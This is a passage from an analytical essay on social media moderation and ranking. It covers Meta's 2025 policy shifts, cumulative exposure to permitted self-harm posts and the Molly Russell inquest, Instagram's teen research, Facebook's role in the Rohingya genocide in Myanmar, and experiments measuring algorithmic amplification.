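In a video on 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta's systems had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta would drop some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. Its filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and the company would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. He said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent posts, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Changes to Meta’s Censorship and Misinformation Policies*.

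Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Facebook staff had told the Dutch ministry in 2020 that the company's strategy included reducing the spread of fact-checked material, so ending the programme removed a reason to demote posts as well as a source of labels. Community Notes replaced it. Users write the corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

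Mündges (2026) pointed out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026 the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, or about one published note for every 28 contributors. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did with fact-checkers. Both can be true if most of the notes are on posts AFP did not fact-check, and a system that requires agreement could well struggle with the most divisive claims.

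Meta is testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, though it has set no date for this. Its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, has urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Meta had started to cut back on demotion earlier. The change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines* shows that Meta replaced the general demotion of borderline content with "a personalized ranking approach" in October 2023. In July 2025 it deleted fourteen more guidelines, including those on sensationalist health posts, suspicious virality and repeat offenders. Meta still demotes some kinds of post for everyone, but it now makes borderline posts less visible "for those who prefer not to see it", according to its *Types of Content We Demote*.

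This respects people's tastes better than a uniform cut, and Zuckerberg's 2018 note had already promised users some choice, with the reduction on by default. But the demotion may no longer discourage authors from posting close to the line. Suppose that 40% of users prefer not to see borderline posts and get the 70% demotion from the table, while the other 60% get none. The post just inside the line then keeps 72% of its reach on average, so it reaches 144 people, compared with 100 for the tame one.

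## How can posts that are each allowed harm a person when they add up?

Cumulative exposure is the total amount of one kind of content a person sees over time, whether or not each post is allowed. A removal threshold doesn't limit it. If a platform deletes every post that its classifier scores above 0.7 for self-harm, it limits how bad any single post can be, but one person can still see any number of posts that score 0.4.

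Imagine a girl who sees 300 posts a day. Some are about loneliness and hopelessness, and none of these scores above 0.4. She tends to linger on them, so a feed ranked by predicted engagement shows her more of them. Over several months, their share of her feed rises from 3% to 10%.

| | Early month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Posts seen in 30 days | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share on the distressing theme | 3% | 10% |
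| Posts on the theme per day | 9 | 30 |
| Posts on the theme per month | 270 | 900 |
| Highest score of any such post | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Posts over the removal threshold | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer who judged these posts one at a time would correctly approve all 270 in the early month and all 900 in the later one, because the rules allow each one. The change would also be hard to see in company-wide figures. If 1,000 of a million similar users went through it while the rest stayed at 3%, the theme's share of all views would rise from 3% to 3.007%.

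Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might remove all of these posts, but it would remove them for everyone, including people they comfort. The girl could also still see 900 posts that score 0.25. If each post can do at most h harm and the harms add up, N posts can do up to N × h harm, and the threshold limits only h.

Whether harm adds up like this is an empirical question. People might get used to sad posts, so the 900th harms them less than the first, or the posts might wear them down, so it harms them more. Timing could matter too, since seeing thirty sad posts in a row is different from seeing thirty spread over a day.

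### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in November 2017. According to PA's *Molly Russell*, the inquest heard that she had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them were related to depression, self-harm or suicide. That is 13% of the total, or an average of 11 to 12 a day.

Nobody knows what share of her feed such posts made up. Sky News' *The digital trail that sheds light on final months* (2022) reported that Instagram could supply only the posts she had interacted with, not everything she had viewed, and had kept nothing from before those six months.

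The evidence of change over time was better for Pinterest. The court compared the varied content she saw there early on with what she saw in the months closer to her death, which focused on depression, self-harm and suicide. Pinterest had also emailed her suggestions under headings such as "10 depression pins you might like" (a pin is a saved image or link). She also chose some of the material herself, saving 469 pins to a board of mostly bleak content and 155 to a more hopeful one called "Stay Strong".

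Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, conceded that the site had not been safe in 2017 because it had left up some content it should have removed. The family's lawyer asked him whether the images in the emails were safe for children. Hoffman replied that Pinterest "wouldn't like anyone spending a lot of time with" such material, according to LBC's *Boss admits Pinterest ‘not safe’ when Molly Russell used site* (2022). His answer was about how much of the material someone sees, which a rule about single posts can't address.

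Meta's witness, Elizabeth Lagone, apologised for the posts that had broken Instagram's rules. She said the posts she was shown were "by and large" permissible, though at least two were not, according to The Media Leader. She argued that some people might find solace in knowing they were not alone, and said experts had warned Instagram that removing such posts could add to the shame of people who were struggling. *After a 14-year-old Instagram user's suicide, Meta apologizes* (Mellor, 2022) reports that when the coroner asked whether she was saying the permitted material was safe for children, she answered, "Yes, it's safe". Her argument is a reasonable case for leaving up a given post, but it doesn't show that a depressed 14-year-old can safely see 2,100 of them.

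The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly had died by self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, he wrote that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she hadn't requested. He thought the material had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

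This is an official finding that a feed helped to cause a death, but the case is only partly an example of permitted posts adding up. Some of the posts Molly saw broke the rules at the time. Instagram also allowed some graphic images of self-harm until 2019, so stricter moderation would have spared her some of the worst posts. The coroner was also judging a single case and could not observe how she would have fared with a different feed.

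### What the companies changed

Walker listed six concerns, mostly about age checks, separate provision for children and parents' access to what their children see. He mentioned algorithms in one, but didn't call for a limit on how much of one theme a platform may show in any of them. He also asked the government to consider whether material that children view should be retained, which would have filled a large gap in his evidence.

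Both companies replied in December 2022. In its *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), Pinterest promised to develop ways to reduce the amount of depressive content it shows teenagers, for example by dropping the "more like this" prompt when a teenager views such a pin. It also said it would remove references to self-harm or suicide in artwork, memes and jokes, rather than only limit their distribution as it had before, and would pay an outside service to test its moderation.

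Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) described measures that were mostly already in place. Instagram put new users under 16 on a setting that recommends less sensitive content. If teenagers had been dwelling on one type of content in Explore, which recommends posts from accounts they don't follow, Instagram also showed them a notification suggesting another topic. The notification responds to repetition, but it leaves the decision to the teenager, who may be in no state to take the advice. The Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report* criticized Meta for not accepting at the inquest that such content was harmful for a child.

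In December 2021, TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. It wrote that such a category "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", as quoted in Engadget's *TikTok will switch up For You recommendations to avoid 'repetitive patterns'*.

In June 2026, Meta announced a similar test that limits how many posts about nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety teenagers see in one session. Meta said such posts can be helpful but should be "balanced with other types of content rather than shown repeatedly", according to Campaign Asia's *Meta rolls out global 13+ content restrictions for teens*. Two months later, Meta agreed in a settlement with 47 US states to change how teenagers use its apps (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

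A limit per session goes beyond judging posts one by one, since the same post can be fine at the start of a session and unwelcome later. But it doesn't cap the monthly total. If the limit were five posts, someone who opened the app six times a day could still see 30 a day, or 900 a month.

### What Meta asked teenagers

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal research from Frances Haugen's documents, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The slide came from a 2019 survey of 22,410 Instagram users in several countries. Respondents first reported whether they had experienced various problems, on Instagram or elsewhere, in the past 30 days. Those with at least one problem then rated whether Instagram had made one of their problems a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had no impact on it.

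The "one in three" refers to girls who already had body-image problems. In its notes on the slides, Facebook said fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered that question. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points, and this sample was not random.

*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), by Facebook's head of research, gives the company's reading of its research. Of the girls with body-image problems, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. Body image was the only one of twelve issues on which more girls answered "worse" than "better". Among girls who had felt lonely, for instance, 51% said Instagram helped and 13% said it made things worse.

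Raychoudhury also stressed that the research did not measure cause and effect. That is correct, but it weakens the reassuring figures as much as the alarming ones, because if teenagers can't tell whether Instagram makes them feel worse, they also can't tell whether it makes them feel better.

Another much-quoted finding was that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. The figures came from an October 2019 report on a survey of about 2,600 teenagers, who ticked the feelings they had experienced in the past month and then said whether any had started on Instagram. Only 16 said their suicidal thoughts had started there. Facebook explained that the slide with these percentages left out teenagers whose problems had not started on Instagram, which by itself roughly doubled the percentages. The company preferred to say "about 1%" of all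 the teenagers surveyed, but that group includes everyone who had no suicidal thoughts, so we can learn little from the figure about the risk to those who did.

Critics of the company rejected the claim that journalists had misrepresented the research. *Research on Instagram and teens*, from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, cited a 2021 survey of 50,590 people in ten countries. In that survey, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw Instagram posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. This sample is far larger, but the survey still relies on people's own judgments about what made them feel worse.

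Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescence, told NPR (*Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think*, 2021) that news coverage and adult disapproval prime teenagers to believe social media is bad for them. When asked, most say it harms them, but in her study of 2,100 adolescents she found little connection between social media use and measures of distress.

A few of the internal studies came closer to addressing how posts add up. In one, researchers held a focus group with fifteen people aged 13 to 21 who had low body image or self-esteem, and had ten users keep diaries for five days. They concluded that "Users' experience of a downward spiral is exacerbated by our platform". The damage could plausibly build up this way, but the evidence comes from a small number of people chosen because they were struggling.

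A much larger 2020 study combined surveys with records of what people did and saw on Instagram. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed made more negative comparisons with others, but the association was reversed for Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts. The company also tested hiding the number of likes on posts, which cut negative comparison by about 2%. Unlike the associations, this test is evidence of an effect, but the effect was small and the test concerned likes rather than repeated themes.

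### What vulnerable teenagers saw

Meta researchers later examined the posts themselves. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal study of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year. The researchers asked them how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled the posts each group of respondents had seen over three months.

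| Share of posts seen | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| "Eating disorder adjacent" content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Wider group of provocative content, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The first row includes posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, or that explicitly judged body types. Instagram doesn't ban such material. The gap is close to the one in the invented example. At 300 posts a day, the vulnerable group would see about 945 such posts a month, and the others would see about 297.

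Meta's existing tools failed to detect 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers were not surprised, because the tools were built to catch posts that break rules, and Meta had only recently begun work on an algorithm for this material. To limit how often someone sees a theme, a company needs classifiers that can recognise it, and Meta mostly lacked these at the time.

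Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Meta's spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to improving its products. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see.

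The study shows that the two groups had different feeds, which the earlier surveys couldn't establish, but it doesn't show that the feeds made anyone feel worse. The researchers acknowledged this, noting that teenagers who felt bad might be seeking the material out. These teenagers might also just pause on it for longer, which a ranking system could treat as interest. Low mood would then come first, but the feed would still be responding to brief pauses with hundreds of extra posts.

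### Small averages and large differences

Studies of social media and well-being usually find small average effects or none, but an average can hide harm to a minority. If 10 teenagers in 100 each lose three points on a well-being scale and the other 90 each gain a third of a point, the average change is zero.

*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 63 Dutch teenagers aged 14 and 15 were asked to report their happiness and recent social media use six times a day for a week. Across the 2,155 reports they sent, the teenagers were on average neither happier nor less happy when they had been using social media. But after passive use, such as reading other people's posts, 46% of them tended to feel better, 44% felt about the same and 10% felt worse.

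That 10% is only about six teenagers. With roughly 34 reports from each participant, some individual results will be off by chance, though there was statistical evidence of real differences. The study is also a poor test of cumulative exposure. It measured whether teenagers had used apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram in the past hour, not what they saw there, and a week is too short for a slow decline to show.

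A platform may not be able to protect vulnerable teenagers by identifying them once, because vulnerability to social media seems to change over time. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) followed 297 adolescents through two three-week studies, six months apart, with up to 126 questionnaires in each. A teenager's response to social media in the first study only weakly predicted their response in the second, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.25. A Covid lockdown between the studies may have affected the results, and noisy estimates would also lower the correlations. Still, the findings suggest that a platform would have to keep watching for changes in a person's feed and state of mind.

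There is also some evidence that the teenagers most at risk may be the ones social media helps most. Vicky Rideout, who surveyed a nationally representative sample, told NPR that 43% of young people said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17% said it made them feel worse. Her research suggests that social media affects a small, severely depressed group more strongly, both for better and for worse. Cutting back on all posts about depression could therefore take support away from the people it was meant to protect.

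### How to test for accumulation

The most direct test would be an experiment that changed only the number of distressing posts. Researchers would recruit teenagers whose feeds had drifted to 10% posts on a distressing theme, then reduce that share to 3% for a random half of them. They would replace the removed posts with ordinary ones so that everyone still saw 300 a day. They would measure depressive symptoms before the change and some weeks after it, using a standard questionnaire that doesn't mention Instagram.

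If an earlier low mood explains the whole association, the group with fewer distressing posts should fare as well as the other group, and no better. If the group with fewer posts improves more, the extra posts caused some of the harm, even if low mood had attracted them. Low mood could lead to more distressing posts, which then worsen the mood.

A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that repetition matters in itself, since someone who sees 900 posts is also more likely to see a single devastating one. A third group could help if its members saw the same 30 posts a day as the unrestricted group, but spread evenly instead of in runs. If they did better than the unrestricted group, part of the harm would come from the sequence, which judging the posts one at a time could not have revealed.

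No participant in this design would see more distressing posts than they would have seen anyway. Leaving the comparison group at 10% is still ethically uncomfortable, and the researchers would need to offer help to anyone whose symptoms got worse. Meta could answer much of the question with its 2026 test of limits on repeated posts if it assigned the limits at random, measured well-being and published the results.

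A weaker but easier method would be to record what consenting teenagers see each day, ask about their mood, and check whether the feed or the mood tends to change first. Platforms would have to keep and share a full record of what each teenager saw, which Instagram could not give the inquest. Neither method could measure suicides directly, because they are too rare to compare between groups of a few thousand people. The groups would also have to be large enough for researchers to study the teenagers who do worst, since the average effect might again be close to zero.

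## Did Facebook fail in Myanmar by missing posts or by spreading them?

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. They killed thousands, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had violated the Genocide Convention, the first time it has condemned a state for genocide, according to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech had contributed to the genocidal acts.

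Much of the hate speech was on Facebook. About 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used the platform in 2018, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018), and for many of them it was practically the whole internet. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant". In its *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), the mission had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tensions and helped make people more receptive to calls for violence. But it also wanted an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, so it did not think it had settled that question.

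Facebook has long maintained that malicious people misused a neutral platform and that it failed to moderate them adequately, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) disputes this and argues that Facebook's own ranking and recommendations spread the hatred.

### The posts Facebook missed

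In mid-2014, Facebook staff told activists that the company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. By April 2018 it had five for 18 million users, according to a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang that Amnesty cites. That June, Facebook told US legislators that it had added "dozens more" over the previous two years, which is hard to reconcile with a total of five. The company has never disclosed how many reviewers it had during the violence.

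Facebook's software could do little to make up for this. Myanmar was the only country with a large online population that had not standardised on Unicode, the international system for encoding text. Two phones could therefore store the same Burmese word as different sequences of characters, and a classifier trained on one sequence might not recognise the other. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before a user reported it, according to Gizmodo.

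That left most of the work to users, whose reports often had no effect. One Rohingya teacher told Amnesty that he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result. In June 2017 a Facebook employee told Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher in Myanmar, that reviews took six hours on average. Her team tested this and found that most took over 48 hours, if they happened at all.

The UN investigators also had trouble getting Facebook to remove a post. It called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly helping them, and people had commented that he should be shot. The investigators reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. A contact at the company got it removed after several weeks, but by then users had shared it more than 1,000 times. Months later the investigators found at least 16 copies.

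Activists had been warning Facebook since 2012. In July 2014 a false rape accusation on the platform set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Activists had tried to alert the company beforehand but got no reply. When the authorities blocked Facebook and an activist wrote to ask about it, an employee answered at once. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017.

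The army also used Facebook covertly. The New York Times reported in 2018 that hundreds of soldiers had run fake accounts, news pages and celebrity pages for about five years, filling them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people were online. A reviewer who saw one of these posts could not easily have told that the army was behind it. In August 2018 Facebook banned the commander-in-chief, the military's television network and dozens of other pages and accounts. Together they had almost 12 million followers, according to CyberScoop.

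Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to carry out an assessment between May and September 2018, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) concluded that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence, but noted that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". When it published the assessment, Facebook (2018) admitted that it had not been doing enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. News outlets treated this as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne". Amnesty's main complaint is that BSR did not examine the effects of ranking.

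By then Facebook had 99 native speakers working on Myanmar. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 posts for hate speech and found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13%. Those percentages don't measure how much hate speech Facebook still missed. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight adverts in Burmese containing hate speech that the UN mission had documented, and Facebook approved all eight.

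### The posts Facebook promoted

Amnesty accepts nearly all of this but argues that even well-funded moderation would probably not have been enough. Moderators act after a post is up, and it can spread across the country before they review it. An aid worker who received death threats in 2017 said friends had reported hundreds of posts about him and Facebook removed many of them, but users had already shared the one showing his passport more than 1,000 times. If the feed ranks such posts higher, people also have a reason to keep writing them.

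Much of Amnesty's evidence comes from documents Frances Haugen disclosed, most of which date from after 2017. In a December 2019 post, an employee wrote that removing reshare predictions from the ranking in experiments had improved Facebook's measures of misinformation and hate. The employee also asked what happens when a company brings viral posts to places where people already "believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups", and answered, "The honest answer is we don't know", whereas Amnesty is much more certain.

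The most direct evidence about Myanmar concerns "chaining", where Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. In 2020, staff investigated a video by Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of the Rohingya, and found that over 70% of its views came from chaining. Facebook then turned off chaining in Myanmar as an emergency measure.

Like the earlier figure of 64% for joins to extremist groups, the 70% needs a baseline. According to the same document, chaining accounted for 53% of the time people in Myanmar spent on video, though it gives 40% elsewhere. If shares of time and shares of views are roughly comparable, the average video got 53 chained views for every 47 others, or 1.1 to 1. Wirathu's got at least 70 for every 30, or 2.3 to 1. So chaining favoured his video about twice as much as the average one. The real gap may be smaller, since people probably watch a video that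 starts by itself for less time than one they chose. This was three years after the massacres. Facebook had banned Wirathu in 2018, so its moderators had missed the video as well.

There is some earlier but less precise evidence. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful material. Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, said that Facebook's algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people. This is quite plausible for a feed ranked by engagement, but nobody outside the company could measure it.

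Facebook also paid for engagement. Its Instant Articles programme, which reached Myanmar in 2016, gave publishers a share of the ad revenue from articles read inside Facebook. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate news outlets. By 2017 only two were, and by 2018 none. Rio told Amnesty that many of the clickbait sites that replaced them ran stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques, and that some of the owners had no political aim. A successful site could earn ten times the average salary.

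### Can the evidence separate them?

If missed posts explain most of the damage, most of the harmful posts should have broken Facebook's rules, and hatred should have spread about as well where posts weren't ranked. If ranking explains most of it, hateful posts should have got a larger share of their views from recommendations than ordinary posts did, and their reach should have changed when Facebook changed its ranking.

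Many of the posts clearly broke the rules, including calls to shoot Muslims. Others were less clear, such as the September 2017 post in which the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote that "our country has no Rohingya race". A reviewer might have taken that for a political claim. Rio thought it difficult to tie the violence to particular posts and attributed more of it to years of sustained campaigning. If she is right, even perfect enforcement of the rules would not have prevented all of the harm, just as it would not for the teenager who sees hundreds of permitted posts about self-harm.

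The army could reach a large audience through its own followers, without relying on recommendations to other users. By the end of 2017, Min Aung Hlaing's official page had over 1.3 million followers and his office's page had over 2.7 million. But Facebook's page recommendations may have brought in some of those followers, and its ranking determined which of a page's posts they saw.

Hatred also spread through private messages, which people forward by hand. In September 2017, one chain message warned Buddhists of an attack by Muslims, while another warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Mobs then reportedly attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. Amnesty also cites a study of the Rwandan genocide, which found 65–77% more killings in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting propaganda. This supports the view that propaganda can lead to violence, but a radio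 station has no ranking system, so the finding is consistent with Facebook having failed either by missing posts or by spreading them.

The timing of events does little to show whether Facebook's feed contributed to the violence. Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" the feed's target in January 2018, too late to have contributed to the violence of 2017, although the feed already favoured engaging posts. In one nationalist group with 55,000 members, interactions with posts rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017. Rohingya militants had just attacked government forces, which is enough to explain the rise without any change in ranking. Instant Articles arrived at about the right time to have played a part, but so did an earlier round of fighting in 2016.

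Facebook's failure to moderate posts before the violence is therefore well established, but the effect of its ranking in those years is plausible and unmeasured. Amnesty's claim that Facebook delivered incitement to the people most likely to act on it seems to rest mainly on how the ranking works in general. Facebook is mostly responsible for the lack of measurements. Chris Sidoti, one of the three UN investigators, told Amnesty that the investigators had no information about how the algorithms worked. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its systems from amplifying hatred, the company declined to answer because of ongoing litigation.

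Meta could settle much of this by publishing how many views of the posts it later removed came from followers, groups, shares and recommendations, with the same breakdown for ordinary posts from the same pages. It would also help to know how long each post was up and whether Facebook tested ranking changes in Myanmar before the violence. Facebook has begun giving data it preserved in 2018 to a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions, but the public has not seen this breakdown.

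### Why the two failures compound

Ranking makes each missed post more harmful. In an invented example, people publish 1,000 hateful posts, and reviewers catch some before anyone sees them. Each of the rest gets 1,000 views, or 2,000 if the ranking favours it.

| Posts caught | Total views, neutral ranking | Total views, ranking that doubles reach |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 80% | 200,000 | 400,000 |

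Better reviewing alone would prevent 75% of the 1.6 million views, and neutral ranking alone would prevent 50%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the two changes would prevent some of the same views. So even with complete data, nobody could split the blame into separate shares for moderation and ranking that add up to 100%.

The speed at which a post spreads also affects how many views its removal prevents. Suppose a post would eventually get 10,000 views, and Facebook removes it after 48 hours. If it has had 2,000 views by then, removal prevents 80% of the total. If the ranking has pushed it to 9,000, removal prevents only 10%. Paying for engagement adds to the problem because it gives people a reason to write more posts, which the same few reviewers have to read.

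Even a company with hardly any Burmese speakers can limit how fast all posts spread, as Facebook staff later proposed for countries at risk of violence. Such limits would also have slowed news and appeals for calm, but that drawback seems small in a country where activists were warning of genocide.

### Claims against Meta

In 2020 Rohingya youth groups in the Bangladeshi camps asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project as compensation. The company refused in February 2021, writing that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". The groups then complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and the complaint was still under consideration in the United States in August 2022.

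In December 2021 Rohingya refugees also began legal action in the United States and Britain, seeking $150 billion. According to the law firm Crowell, the two women who sued in the United States alleged that Meta had arranged for phones to come with Facebook installed and had adjusted its algorithms to boost negative posts. They argued that the service and its recommendations were a defective product. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reported that a district judge dismissed the case because the women had missed a two-year deadline.

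In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It ruled in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that the claims fail under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The court applied Section 230 to recommendations as well, so the plaintiffs could not avoid it by blaming the algorithms instead of the moderators. According to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*, the court also rejected their attempt to have foreign law applied instead.

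The judges had some reservations about this result and signalled concern about how much the law protects, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026). The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, 2026).

Facebook faces both accusations in a case from Ethiopia. In October 2021, during the civil war, gunmen shot and killed Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, outside his home. Meareg says that for weeks Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts calling for his father's murder, some with his photo and address, and that the company ignored repeated requests to remove them. He sued in Kenya in 2022, but by August 2026 no court had heard the case, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world*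 (2026). If his account is right, Facebook repeated both failures four years after the violence in Myanmar.

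## What do experiments show about the effects of ranking?

Nobody outside Facebook could measure what its ranking did in Myanmar, but elsewhere researchers have tested ranking by giving randomly chosen users a different feed. Because the users are chosen at random, any differences that emerge between them and other users are probably due to the feed. These experiments find large effects on what people see, smaller effects on how they feel as they read, and small or undetectable effects on most of their beliefs.

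### What people see

When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They measured amplification, the extra exposure that posts get from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline, in this case the chronological feed:

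amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

At 0%, the two groups are equally likely to see the posts. At 100%, people with the ranked feed are twice as likely to see them.

The study covered tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified all the major parties, some by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. Many people believed that ranking favored the political extremes, but far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

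The difference between left and right disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, even if they see several of its politicians. Suppose two politicians from one party reach the same 100 people in chronological feeds, and ranking doubles each one's reach to 200. If both still have the same audience, the party reaches 200 people and its amplification is 100%. If their audiences no longer overlap, the party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300%. So whether Twitter "favoured the right" depends partly on whether one measures parties or individual politicians.

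Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tone of ranked and chronological tweets in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users, then asked the users to rate them. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents.

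Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. The researchers therefore built a third feed from the tweets each user had said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to the other side, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

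In a 2024 experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, engagement-based ranking also amplified toxic political posts and posts that appealed to group loyalty and moral emotion. A redesigned feed reduced this amplification without hurting users' overall experience, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

The results from Facebook were more mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw fewer uncivil posts. Facebook's ranking thus seemed to reduce how much people saw from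 untrustworthy sources but increase the number of uncivil posts they saw.

### The dispute over the 2020 election studies

That experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and during that time Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of election fraud. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election.

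This weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources but probably doesn't overturn it. Guess and colleagues found that content from these sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study and had not affected the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22% (1 − 0.591/0.76). The changes began almost six weeks into the study, so the gap might have been larger. This calculation is rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently.

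The emergency changes seem a bigger problem for the study's results on attitudes. Meta had deliberately calmed the ranked feed, so comparing its users with the chronological group shows little about the feed Facebook ran in an ordinary month. In *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), the editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, warned that Meta's emergency efforts might have swayed the conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

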